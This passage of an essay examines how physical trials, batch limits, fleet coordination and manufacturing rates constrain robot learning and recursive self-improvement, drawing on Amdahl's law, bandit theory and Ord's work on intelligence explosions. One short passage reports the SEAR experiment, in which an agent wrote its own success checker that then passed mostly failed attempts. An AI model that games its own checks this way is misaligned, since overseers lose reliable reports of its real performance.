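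McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula. Let S be the number of updates a network needs to reach a given performance, and E the number of examples. S_min is the fewest updates that could be enough, with enormous batches, and E_min the fewest examples, with tiny ones. Then

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size, B_crit. For a batch of B examples, the formula becomes

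S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. When the batch is much smaller than this, doubling it nearly halves the number of updates. When the batch is much larger, doubling it barely reduces the number of updates and nearly doubles the number of examples used.

Suppose that learning to insert a pin takes at least 1,000 updates and at least 100,000 trials, so the critical batch size is 100. Suppose also that each arm makes one half-minute trial per update and that computing takes no time.

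| Arms | Updates | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 101,000 | 35 days |
| 10 | 11,000 | 110,000 | 3.8 days |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 million | 9.2 hours |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 8.3 hours |

The first hundred arms make learning about 50 times as fast, and the other 999,900 only double that speed. This is Amdahl's law when 1/101 of the work must be done serially.

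McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, language and games, but not on robots. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for one small network to more than 10 million observations for five-against-five Dota 2, a video game. It usually grew at least tenfold during training. The researchers also expect it to be larger for harder tasks, especially those where rewards are rare or come late, as they do in many robot skills. If a robot skill had a critical batch size like Dota's, about 11,000 robots recording 30 observations a second could each usefully contribute half a minute of data to every update. A large fleet may therefore help much more with a hard skill than with a single pin.

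The formula predicts the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten, and it counts updates rather than rounds of physical trials. Many robot-learning methods store their trials and learn from each one repeatedly, so 1,000 updates may need far fewer than 1,000 rounds on the robots. A better training method could also lower S_min. The 8.3 hours in the table are therefore a limit on one method of learning and aren't a physical limit.

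### How few rounds can be enough

A fleet of arms can shorten the earlier search for the highest safe speed among 1,024 settings. One arm needs ten trials in a row, but 31 arms need only two rounds. In the first round they test 31 evenly spaced speeds at once, which leaves 32 candidates, and in the second another 31 trials find the answer. Finishing in one round takes 1,023 arms. Cutting ten rounds to two therefore takes 31 times as many arms, and cutting two to one multiplies that number by another 33.

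That example assumes noise-free results. The usual model for noisy trials is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An experimenter has K options, such as different ways of gripping a pin, and each succeeds at an unknown average rate. Regret is the total shortfall over T trials compared with always using the best option. In the batched version, the experimenter must choose all the trials in a batch before seeing any of that batch's results, as a fleet does when all its robots act at once.

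Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how the number of batches, M, affects the regret. In the worst case, the lowest achievable regret grows roughly as

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a million trials, the part that depends on T comes to:

| Batches | Exponent of T | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
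| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| no limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

With one batch, the fleet has to choose a grip for every trial before it sees any results. If it splits a million trials evenly between two grips, it uses the worse grip half a million times. With two batches, it can try both grips in the first 10,000 trials and use the better one for the other 990,000. With three, the batches end after about 2,700, 139,000 and a million trials, and after each of the first two, the fleet drops any grip that is clearly worse.

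The number of batches needed to come close to the unlimited case grows only as log log T, so going from a million trials to a trillion adds about one batch. Gao and colleagues also showed that adjusting the batch sizes along the way hardly helps. An earlier paper, *Batched bandit problems* (2015), covered two options, with particular attention to two, three or four batches because clinical trials rarely allow many more.

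This is a serious problem for premise 3, because if a handful of rounds is enough, a large fleet can do most of its trials at once, leaving very little serial time. A stricter goal is to do nearly as well as possible whenever one option is clearly better. That takes on the order of log T rounds for T trials, which is still only about a dozen rounds for a million trials.

The theorem is limited because a bandit problem starts with a complete list of options whose success rates never change. An experimenter who has such a list and doesn't mind wasted trials can identify the best option in one big round. In research, though, people usually think of the next option because of the last result, and the theorem doesn't cover how many rounds it takes to complete the list.

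### Eight robot stations and their coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs on its own. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) describes such agents doing robot research on up to eight robots at once. Each station had two six-jointed arms with grippers, several cameras, a computer with one graphics card, and its own agent. The agents shared code and results through Git, a tool programmers use to track and merge changes, and copied whatever worked at other stations.

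In the first of two stages, people helped the agents write programs to reset the scene and judge each attempt. For the judging program, someone recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the program had to be. The judging program for pins combined camera images, the gripper's height and the force on it. The arms could run unattended because their gripping force was limited, so a misaligned pin made them stall instead of breaking something. Resetting and judging had given Mirchandani and colleagues a lot of trouble, but here people had to help with these chores only once per task.

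In the second stage the agents worked alone. They read research papers, changed the training code, ran trials, studied the logs and decided what to try next. They had four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting the end off a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (running Kimi K2.6).

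All three agents solved Push-T in a simulator. Codex and Claude Code reached 95 percent success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot. Friction and the movement of the block varied between trials and between machines, so it was harder to tell whether a code change had helped. This fits the point about noise in premise 3.

The best policies reached 99 percent success on the tasks shown, but the robot had up to eight tries to succeed. The tries weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its last failure, and recovering from failure is a useful skill. If they had been independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44 percent of tries would have scored 99 percent. Success within eight tries is a much lower standard than the 30,000 successes in a row that a factory might want.

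Going from one robot and agent to eight cut the time to solve Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time for pins from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes. Eight times the robots therefore made research a little over twice as fast, while total robot time roughly tripled, from 5 to 16 hours for Push-T.

Each robot also spent a smaller share of its time working. Robots stood idle while their agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, and agents in larger teams spent more time summarising one another's work. Their token use per minute grew roughly in line with team size up to four agents, then much faster at eight. The newsletter Import AI (2026) commented that such work doesn't "naturally parallelize", but noted that teams sometimes finished with a better score than a single agent.

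Human teams have a similar problem. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) discusses it as Brooks's law, the software engineer Frederick Brooks's observation that adding people to a late project makes it later. The number of pairs who may need to communicate grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 6 pairs among four agents to 28 among eight.

The agents' ideas also depended on one another. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page charts 86 ideas that one team tried for the pin task, only a few of which raised the team's average success rate. One of the largest gains, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding a training term that kept the policy close to its demonstrations. Adjusting the weight of that term later added 0.4 points, and no agent could have tested this adjustment until one of them had added the term.

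### What Amdahl's law makes of these times

If t₁ is the time one robot takes and t_N the time N robots take, Amdahl's law gives the serial share as

s = (N × t_N/t₁ − 1) / (N − 1)

The table applies this to ENPIRE and to the time AgiBot's robots took to reach 80 percent success at restocking groceries, but only as an illustration.

| Experiment | Robots | Time | Speed-up | Implied s | Implied ceiling |
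|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE, Push-T | 1 to 8 | 5 to 2 hours | 2.5 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| ENPIRE, pins | 1 to 8 | 90 to 40 minutes | 2.3 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| SOP, groceries | 1 to 2 | 173.6 to 126.5 minutes | 1.4 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| SOP, groceries | 1 to 4 | 173.6 to 71.7 minutes | 2.4 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

The first row implies that a million robots would solve Push-T only 3.2 times as fast as one, but the grocery results give good reason to doubt such ceilings. There, the result for two robots implies a maximum speedup of 2.2, yet four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one. *SOP* describes its gains as near-linear, which is generous for that result. It also gives only one time for each fleet size, so luck could easily account for differences like these.

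The ENPIRE times are approximate too, and the single robot took more than 90 minutes on the pins, so the true serial share for that task may be below 0.37. Amdahl's law also assumes that the serial share stays fixed as the fleet grows. If agents spend more and more time reading one another's reports, a very large team could be slower than a medium-sized one. But a large fleet might take on harder tasks that keep more robots busy, as Gustafson argued about computers.

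The main caveat is that part of the serial share in ENPIRE is time robots spend waiting for agents to think. Faster language models and better ways of dividing the work would both shorten that time. ENPIRE is therefore weak evidence that the physical world limits the pace of robot research, because slow thinking and poor coordination were at least partly responsible for limiting the pace at eight stations.

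### Merging what the copies learn

A fleet saves time only if each robot benefits from what the others learn. The most common method is to pool the robots' recordings and train one policy centrally. In AgiBot's system, each robot uploads the recording of an attempt when it finishes, and a central computer continuously trains the policy on these recordings. New weights usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and the robots switch to them between attempts.

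*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger test, with up to 96 robots. They started with a policy that people had trained using demonstrations and corrections, then learned only from their own attempts. When an attempt failed, the training program took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It then searched successful attempts by any robot in the fleet for the moments most similar in camera image and joint position, and trained more often on what the robots did at those moments.

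On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. Each rate comes from 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the policy had not just adapted to particular machines. With 120 trials, the improved policy's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Larger fleets generally produced better policies in the same time, but they also collected more data, so this doesn't show how much sooner a larger fleet reaches a given level of performance.

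People still had to reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or failure. At four minutes per attempt, 96 robots finish 24 attempts a minute. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3 percent of robot time because the other robots kept working. At the same rate, a million robots would have about eight faults a second, and a training program that waited for every robot would never update the model.

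Moving the data also becomes difficult. A recording of one phone-packaging attempt takes up 1.58 gigabytes. A million robots would produce 53 terabits a second, or about 21 million terabytes in 37 days. A company would surely compress the recordings and discard most of them, but it would have to decide which ones matter before training on them.

Another method is to merge updates instead of recordings. Each robot's computer works out how its own trials would change the weights, and a central computer averages the changes. If all robots start from the same weights and contribute equally many trials, the average equals the update from one large batch, so the critical batch size limits this method too. Sending updates doesn't always save bandwidth, because an uncompressed update for OpenVLA would be as large as the policy itself, about the size of nine phone-packaging recordings.

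Robots can send updates less often if each trains its own copy for a while before the central computer averages the copies' weights. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google tested this in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), with networks that recognised handwritten digits. Averaging the weights of two networks trained on different examples produced a network better than either when they had started from the same weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different random weights, presumably because the two had stored what they learned in different places. Copies of one policy start from the same weights, but they may gradually lose that advantage if they train separately for too long.

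Training on new experience can destroy old skills, whichever method a developer uses. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this catastrophic interference in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

The usual remedy is to keep training on old examples along with the new ones. AgiBot's system gives every task equal weight and takes at least a fifth of each task's training data from older demonstrations. Trained this way, a single policy restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes with success rates of 94 to 98 percent. But the policy learned all three kinds of task together, and *SOP* leaves open whether a fleet can keep adding new skills without forgetting old ones. The 96-robot system trains on a moving window of recent successes, so old ones eventually drop out. In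 a fleet of a million, skills for rare situations may be most at risk, because nearly all of the new data would come from common situations.

### A taxi fleet and a protein laboratory

Rare situations are also where a large fleet has its greatest advantage. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, which would take an average American driver nearly 10,000 years. Something that happens once in a million miles has probably happened to the fleet more than a hundred times, but most people would never experience it.

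But finding a rare problem is only the first step in correcting it. In November 2025, the school district of Austin, Texas, said that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times that school year. Five of those violations came after Waymo had told the district about a software update. More cars would have revealed both the original fault and the update's failure sooner, but Waymo couldn't have learned from that failure until it had tried the update.

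In laboratory work, an AI can sometimes make progress with very few rounds of experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply, using the protein-making machinery of cells without growing the cells themselves. GPT-5 proposed a large set of mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next set. In six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent compared with the previous best method. At one hour per mixture, testing them one after another would have taken about four years.

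Both companies have an interest in the result, the experiments covered a single protein, and people still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures. The task was also unusually close to a bandit problem, because GPT-5 was mostly choosing amounts of known ingredients and each test was quick. Six rounds of six-month mouse studies would have taken three years, however many mice the laboratory had.

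## Whether gains compound, and how long each round takes

How long a round takes matters most if each round also makes the next one more productive, as Good's intelligence explosion would require. A robot arm that gains two percentage points in every round of practice keeps improving, but each round is no more productive than the last.

In reviews published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues looked for robots that achieve recursive gains. The two groups used different definitions, but both concluded that none of the physical studies they reviewed demonstrates such a gain.

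### A better robot and a better way of improving

Suppose the arm practises with a scoring program that gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and it gradually jams fewer pins. So far, only its policy has changed. A coding agent then notices that the program gives a 1 for bent pins and corrects it. The next policy learns from better scores, so the way the arm learns has improved too. The process would become recursive only if the agent learned something from this correction that improved its later corrections, including corrections to itself.

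Zhou and colleagues sort robot systems into six levels according to what a system changes on its own and where the benefit appears.

| Level | What the system changes and keeps | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, or only with people's help | |
| L1 | How it does the task | Same task |
| L2 | Also how it improves | Same task |
| L3 | How it does tasks | Other tasks |
| L4 | Also how it improves | Other tasks |
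| L5 | As L4, and independent tests confirm that each new way of improving beats the last | Other tasks |

The levels measure autonomy as much as skill. HIL-SERL's policy seated the memory module 100 times out of 100, but it would count as L0 by these rules because it learned from a person's corrections. Two tasks count as different only if they need different skills or the same skills in a different order. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking one from a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot has to open the door. An arm that learned to handle a thousand sizes of pin could therefore still be at L1.

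L5 doesn't require progress to accelerate. Each new way of improving only has to beat its predecessor from the same starting point and with the same budget. Suppose one training method removes half of the arm's remaining failures and its successor removes 60 percent. If the arm starts at 60 percent success, the first method raises it to 80 percent, and the second then raises it from 80 to 92. The second method is better, but it adds 12 points rather than 20 because there were fewer failures left to remove.

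### How to test for a recursive gain

A robot may also improve faster every month because its owners keep buying computers or because its engineers are learning. Luo and colleagues therefore propose two tests, R1 and R2, that hold everything constant except what the system has learned about improving. They use the term "improver" for whatever revises the learning procedure. In the example it is the coding agent, but it could be a person or a fixed search program.

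Let J(I) be the success rate of a fresh policy trained with a procedure that improver I devised for failures it had never encountered. Let I₀ be the improver before it learned from past repairs, and I₁ the same improver with that knowledge. The first test is

R1: J(I₁) > J(I₀)

For the second test, I₁ revises itself twice, working from the same new records each time. In one revision it can use what it learned from the past repairs, which produces I₂. In the other it can't, which produces a control, I₂*. Then

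R2: J(I₂) > J(I₁) and J(I₂) > J(I₂*)

The comparison with I₁ excludes revisions that change nothing useful. The comparison with I₂* excludes gains the improver would have made without the knowledge, for example because the new records were especially informative.

The full experiment takes two rounds and trains four policies on real hardware, one each for I₀, I₁, I₂ and I₂*. Luo and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,200 practice attempts, based on a figure of 300 per policy from an earlier robot study. The estimate covers one run and excludes evaluation, resets and repetition with other kinds of failure.

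Those omissions can easily take more time than the practice. As calculated earlier, telling a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time from one that succeeds 85 percent of the time takes about 460 trials of each, or 1,840 for four policies. At half a minute per trial, including resets, the trials would take about 15 hours and bring one run to about 25 hours. Ten runs on each of three kinds of failure would take one robot a month of continuous work, or eight robots four days, which a well-equipped laboratory could manage.

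Training the improver is likely to take more robot time. It learns from records of earlier repairs, and each record requires at least one round of learning, judged by physical trials. At 300 half-minute trials per record, a thousand records would take 2,500 robot-hours. Luo and colleagues therefore expect records to build up slowly on robots. They suggest screening candidate changes in simulation first, but a team would then have to show that the simulator screens them correctly.

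### The nearest results so far

Several robot systems already keep notes on their repairs. ENPIRE's agents, for example, carried a written summary from the pin task over to the graphics-card task, but nobody repeated the second task without the summary to measure how much it helped. HARBOR, a system that designs rewards in simulation, took 30 minutes to redesign a reward for stacking three cubes with access to its earlier experience and four hours without it. The task was the same both times, so HARBOR may have reused a stored answer.

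Luo and colleagues consider PhysEvo the clearest physical example of a system that edits the tools it uses to make improvements. One of its agents revises the robot's tools and skills, as well as the diagnostic tools the agent uses to find faults. PhysEvo scored 62 percent on simulated tasks with new layouts, compared with 47.2 percent for the best published competitor. A real arm succeeded in 21 of 25 trials while the revisions continued. The experiments lack a control run in which the agent can't change its diagnostic tools.

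Researchers have run such controls on some purely digital systems. In HyperAgents, an agent that could rewrite itself reached a median score of 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, while the same agent in fixed form reached 0.213 after the same number of iterations. Coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving when the improved versions made the changes, but soon levelled off when the original version made them all. A third system, AIDE², did not benefit. When its improved agent took over improving agents, the final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed version.

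Being good at a task is also a weak sign of being good at self-improvement. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another coding system, an agent's benchmark score correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the quality of its self-modified descendants. Rising robot success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether robots are approaching recursive self-improvement.

No one has demonstrated recursive self-improvement in robots, so any forecast in which robots improve their own learning at a compounding rate is an extrapolation from software. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that it can't work in robots, since hardly anyone has run the right comparison.

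### Why a gain may not carry forward

Luo and colleagues name four conditions for a gain to help the next round: the feedback is informative, the rest of the system can use the change, the change stays useful when circumstances shift, and practice can continue safely and affordably.

Feedback becomes less informative as successes accumulate, and it can also be wrong. In SEAR, a simulated experiment, an agent wrote its own success checker and saved it for later use. The checker went on to pass 699 attempts, of which 91 percent had failed. The run ended at 4.6 percent success, while two other runs without the checker reached 15.5 and 23.6 percent. In another simulated study, an agent added skills over 123 rounds and its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed the target task. Its vision could not represent a relation between objects that the task depended on, so more rounds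 would not have been enough.

The gain from improving one part of a system can also be limited by another part that hasn't changed. SILVR plans a robot's movements as video, which a separate network translates into motor commands. When its developers improved the planner in simulation but left the translator alone, the old translator limited the gain. This resembles Amdahl's law, except that the unchanged part limits quality instead of speed.

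Shifting circumstances are a particular problem for world models, because an improving policy moves in ways that are rare in the recordings they learned from. In PlayWorld, as a policy practiced longer inside such a model, its imagined reward kept rising but its success on the real robot fell. A hardware change such as a new gripper may also make an old force limit useless, but the strategy of letting go, backing off and trying again still works.

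Practice can continue only while nothing important breaks. Zhou and colleagues point out that a safety bound for one round does not cover a series of rounds. If each round has an independent 1 percent chance of wrecking the gripper, the gripper has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds.

All four conditions can hold for a while. ACCRUE, which carries small networks from one task to the next, cut the real-robot training time for later tasks by 31 to 68.5 percent. This gives some support to the idea that rounds can get shorter, but it comes from a limited series of tasks and doesn't show that rounds would keep getting shorter indefinitely.

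### Generation time and doubling time

If gains do compound, how fast can they grow? Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, worked out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how the answer depends on the length of a round. He separates two quantities that forecasts often merge. Generation time, T, is the length of one round. Doubling time, D, is how long ability takes to double, and it also depends on how much each round adds:

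D = T / log₂(A_after / A_before)

A round that lasts a month and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that lasts two months and quadruples it.

If each round of improvement lasts a year and raises a system's ability by the square of its current level, then A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)², where A(n) is the system's ability after n rounds.

| End of year | Ability | Doubling time in that year |
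|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

This is much faster than exponential growth, under which the doubling time would stay the same. Ability is still finite on every date, because each year contains one round and each round adds a finite amount. A forecaster who looked only at the third column might wrongly conclude that ability will become infinite in the next few years.

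A curve that goes to infinity at a definite date has a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. People use such a curve because it may fit for a while before some limit takes over, and the question is then which limit and when.

### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that ability has a vertical asymptote exactly when

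T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each gain is finite, so the total gain by that date is finite too. If the gains have a finite total, ability stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many rounds. But if the lengths have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and ability passes every level before then.

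Suppose each round adds 1 to ability and takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months. The rounds last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to 24 months. Ability therefore grows without limit as month 24 approaches, even though every round adds the same amount.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a reason why rounds might shrink like this. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling also makes the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the rest take one year, six months, three months and so on, and computer speed grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches.

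If three months of each doubling are physical work that faster thinking can't shorten, only the other 21 months of the first round can shrink in later rounds. After four years, Solomonoff's researchers would have completed three doublings, making computers eight times as fast. As in Amdahl's law, the fixed three months eventually make up nearly all of each round, so speed grows about sixteenfold a year. That growth is exponential, with no asymptote.

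The same happens in the example where each round adds 1. If no round can take less than a month, the first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round takes one month. At 24 months, ability has risen by 5 instead of becoming infinite, and it then grows linearly by 12 a year. A floor of one day would raise that rate to 365 a year, but growth would still be linear.

Rounds can shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote if they shrink too slowly. If the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the total time grows without limit. If it takes 12/n² months instead, the total is just under 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same difference in his own version of Solomonoff's model, which produces an asymptote if machines speed up quadratically from one generation to the next, but not if they speed up linearly.

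Whether growth has an asymptote is a poor guide to its speed. Ord compares two extreme cases. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A. This has no asymptote, but a system that starts at 1 passes 10⁶⁰⁰ within 25 months. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. This has an asymptote, but only after about 100 years. Over the next decade, the case without an asymptote is far more worrying.

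### What a floor leaves open

If every round of improvement for robots must include a physical step with a minimum duration, their ability can't become infinite in a finite time. It can still grow faster than exponentially, as the table of one-year rounds shows. With one-month rounds, the system in that table would go from an ability of 1 to over three million in five months.

We therefore can't tell much about the speed of improvement from the minimum time per round unless we also know the gain per round. Suppose each round has to end with the 40-hour reliability test of the memory-module robot, and everything else is instant. That allows 219 rounds a year. Ability then grows almost ninefold in a year if each round adds 1 percent, and more than a billionfold if each adds 10 percent. If each round instead has to include a six-month mouse study, a 10 percent gain per round compounds to 21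 percent a year.

Ord finds it plausible that growth could go through several phases, with each round of improvement adding a fixed proportion to ability. In this scenario, growth is exponential at human speed at first. It steepens as AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter, then becomes a faster exponential once rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off as ability approaches some ceiling. The steep middle phase could look like the approach to a vertical asymptote. Ord notes that even growth rates that climb from 10 to 20 to 30 percent in successive months don't imply an asymptote, because they can keep rising this way forever without the curve reaching infinity.

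For a physical skill, rounds may also get longer. The arm's gains shrank when measured by success rate, which rose from 60 to 80 to 92 percent, but grew when measured by attempts per failure, which rose from 2.5 to 5 to 12.5. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, while the number of attempts per failure can rise without limit. Ord uses a similar pair of measures to show that a quantity can go to infinity merely because a machine stops making mistakes.

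Tests get longer in proportion to this second measure. The memory-module robot's 40-hour test rules out a failure rate above one in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 17 days, and one in a million would take five and a half months. If each round of training makes the robot ten times as reliable, and somebody has to confirm this before the next round begins, each round takes ten times as long as the last and reliability rises only in proportion to time. More robots can share the test, but keeping the rounds equally long would require ten times as many robots each round.

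At present, computation may be the slowest part of a robot's round. Luo and colleagues describe tests by Cai and colleagues (2026) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots. In simulation, tasks with 8 to 76 seconds of commanded motion took an average of 55 minutes of computation. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, deliberation took up about 90 percent of each run, and one manipulation trial lasted over an hour. Faster chips could make such runs up to ten times as fast before the robot's own movements became the limit. The slowness of today's robots is therefore poor evidence of the minimum time a round physically requires.

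### Equations without rounds

Many forecasts use continuous equations, in which ability has a rate of growth at each instant and there are no rounds. Ord traces a recent version to Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), who model AI systems that do AI research as well as people. Their A stands for efficiency, the amount of research labour that a given amount of computing supplies. With C for the amount of computing, total labour is C × A, and efficiency grows as

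dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, so that twice as many achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing stays constant, this simplifies to

dA/dt = k A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, which happens if λ exceeds β, the curve rises to infinity in a finite time.

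This is consistent with the theorem because the equation assumes that every gain takes effect at once, with a generation time of zero from the start. The continuous version of the one-year rounds is dA/dt = A², with ability again starting at 1. In this version, ability goes to infinity at the end of the first year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

A continuous equation can still be a good approximation. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the howl builds up in steps of that length, which are usually too short to notice. How good the approximation is depends on how long each step is compared with the doubling time.

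Suppose r is 1.2 and efficiency initially grows at 50 percent a year. The continuous equation then predicts an asymptote after ten years, but it becomes unreliable roughly when its predicted doubling time becomes shorter than a round. This happens after about 2.8 years with one-year rounds, when efficiency has risen fivefold, and after 9.4 years with one-month rounds, when efficiency has risen more than a millionfold. A minimum round length of one month would therefore remove the asymptote but leave almost all of the growth before it intact, while a minimum of one year would affect growth much earlier.

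These parameters are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If r were 0.9, there would be no asymptote for a floor to remove. Some continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, also grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred that form because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

Ord also objects that the model of Davidson and colleagues describes an explosion of labour but leaves out improvements in intelligence, so he regards it as something like a lower bound. But unlimited labour would not necessarily bring unlimited ability. He doubts that current methods, even with infinite computing, would master every kind of intellectual work that lacks a clean way to score results. Physical skills often have the same problem, as the sock-folding robots showed.

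### Improvements that overlap

Real developers start each round before the previous one ends. A company may start a new experiment every hour and install a small improvement every day, even if each takes months from idea to result. Its progress then looks smooth, and a model in which progress jumps once a year seems too crude.

Ord's answer is an equation with a delay:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Ability changes continuously, but its growth rate at any moment depends on the system's ability a time T earlier, when work on the current improvements began. If this delay is fixed, ability still cannot become infinite in a finite time. Growth during the first period of length T depends only on ability before that period, which is finite, so ability is finite when the period ends. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

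For a comparison with the earlier table, let f(A) = A², let the delay be one year, and suppose ability had been 1 for the whole year before the start. At the end of successive years, it is 2, 4.3, 13 and 78. The version with separate rounds reached 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Overlap smooths the curve, but on these assumptions it even makes growth slower, because much of each year's progress comes from work that began when the system was less able. (A company that overlaps its projects may of course also run more of them, which would speed things up.)

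The result applies to small improvements too, unless the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If an improvement has to be tested on a real pin, the delay can't shrink below the time the trials take.

The question is harder when delays vary. Some improvements need months of physical work, while others, such as a change to the program through which a model uses its tools, can show a benefit within seconds. Even if the slow improvements have a minimum delay, an asymptote is still possible if the quick ones can produce unlimited gains with ever shorter delays. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any loop's delay can get arbitrarily close to zero. He also expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements if everything else stays the same, since an agent that keeps rewriting the program around an unchanged model will soon find little left to fix.

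If the quick improvements need occasional physical results to continue, those results will limit the overall speed, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

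## How fast the number of bodies can grow

New weights can reach a robot in about 19 minutes, but a fleet of a million humanoids would take years to manufacture at present rates of production. If the number of robots can grow only slowly, this places a physical limit on AI that faster learning doesn't remove.

### Robots in service today

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate the stock doubles about every eight years. The Romanian news site DC News' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports that factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, which implies that about 180,000 old ones dropped out of the count. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en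 fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports that the federation expects annual installations to grow by about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

Few of these machines could use a copied policy without modification. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that industrial arms have been strong and precise for half a century but couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Adding cameras and a learned policy to some of them would probably be quicker than building new arms.

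Humanoids are still rare. The federation counted them for the first time in 2025 and found about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use. Many buyers wanted them to collect training data rather than to do work, and carmakers testing humanoids usually had fewer than ten, according to DC News. Bank of America expects deliveries of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, though it may be counting kinds of buyer that the federation leaves out. Even at 90,000 a year, delivering a million humanoids would take about 11 years.

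Beyond a certain fleet size, extra robots increase the work done much more than they increase learning, so the number of robots matters most for how soon they could transform industry.

### Two ways to estimate a doubling time

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast the number of robots could grow if robots built the robots and the factories. They assume today's machines and cheap AI that controls a robot as well as people control their own bodies, so they also assume that robots have already learned the necessary skills.

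The estimate they trust more compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all the added value had been new buildings and machines, their total value would have doubled in about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6).

Two corrections lengthen this estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio leaves out labour, which is very roughly half of the total cost. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper than people, and think running factories day and night would more than make up for the remaining labour cost. They also suggest that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That brings their estimate down to a year or less, but this correction has the least evidence behind it.

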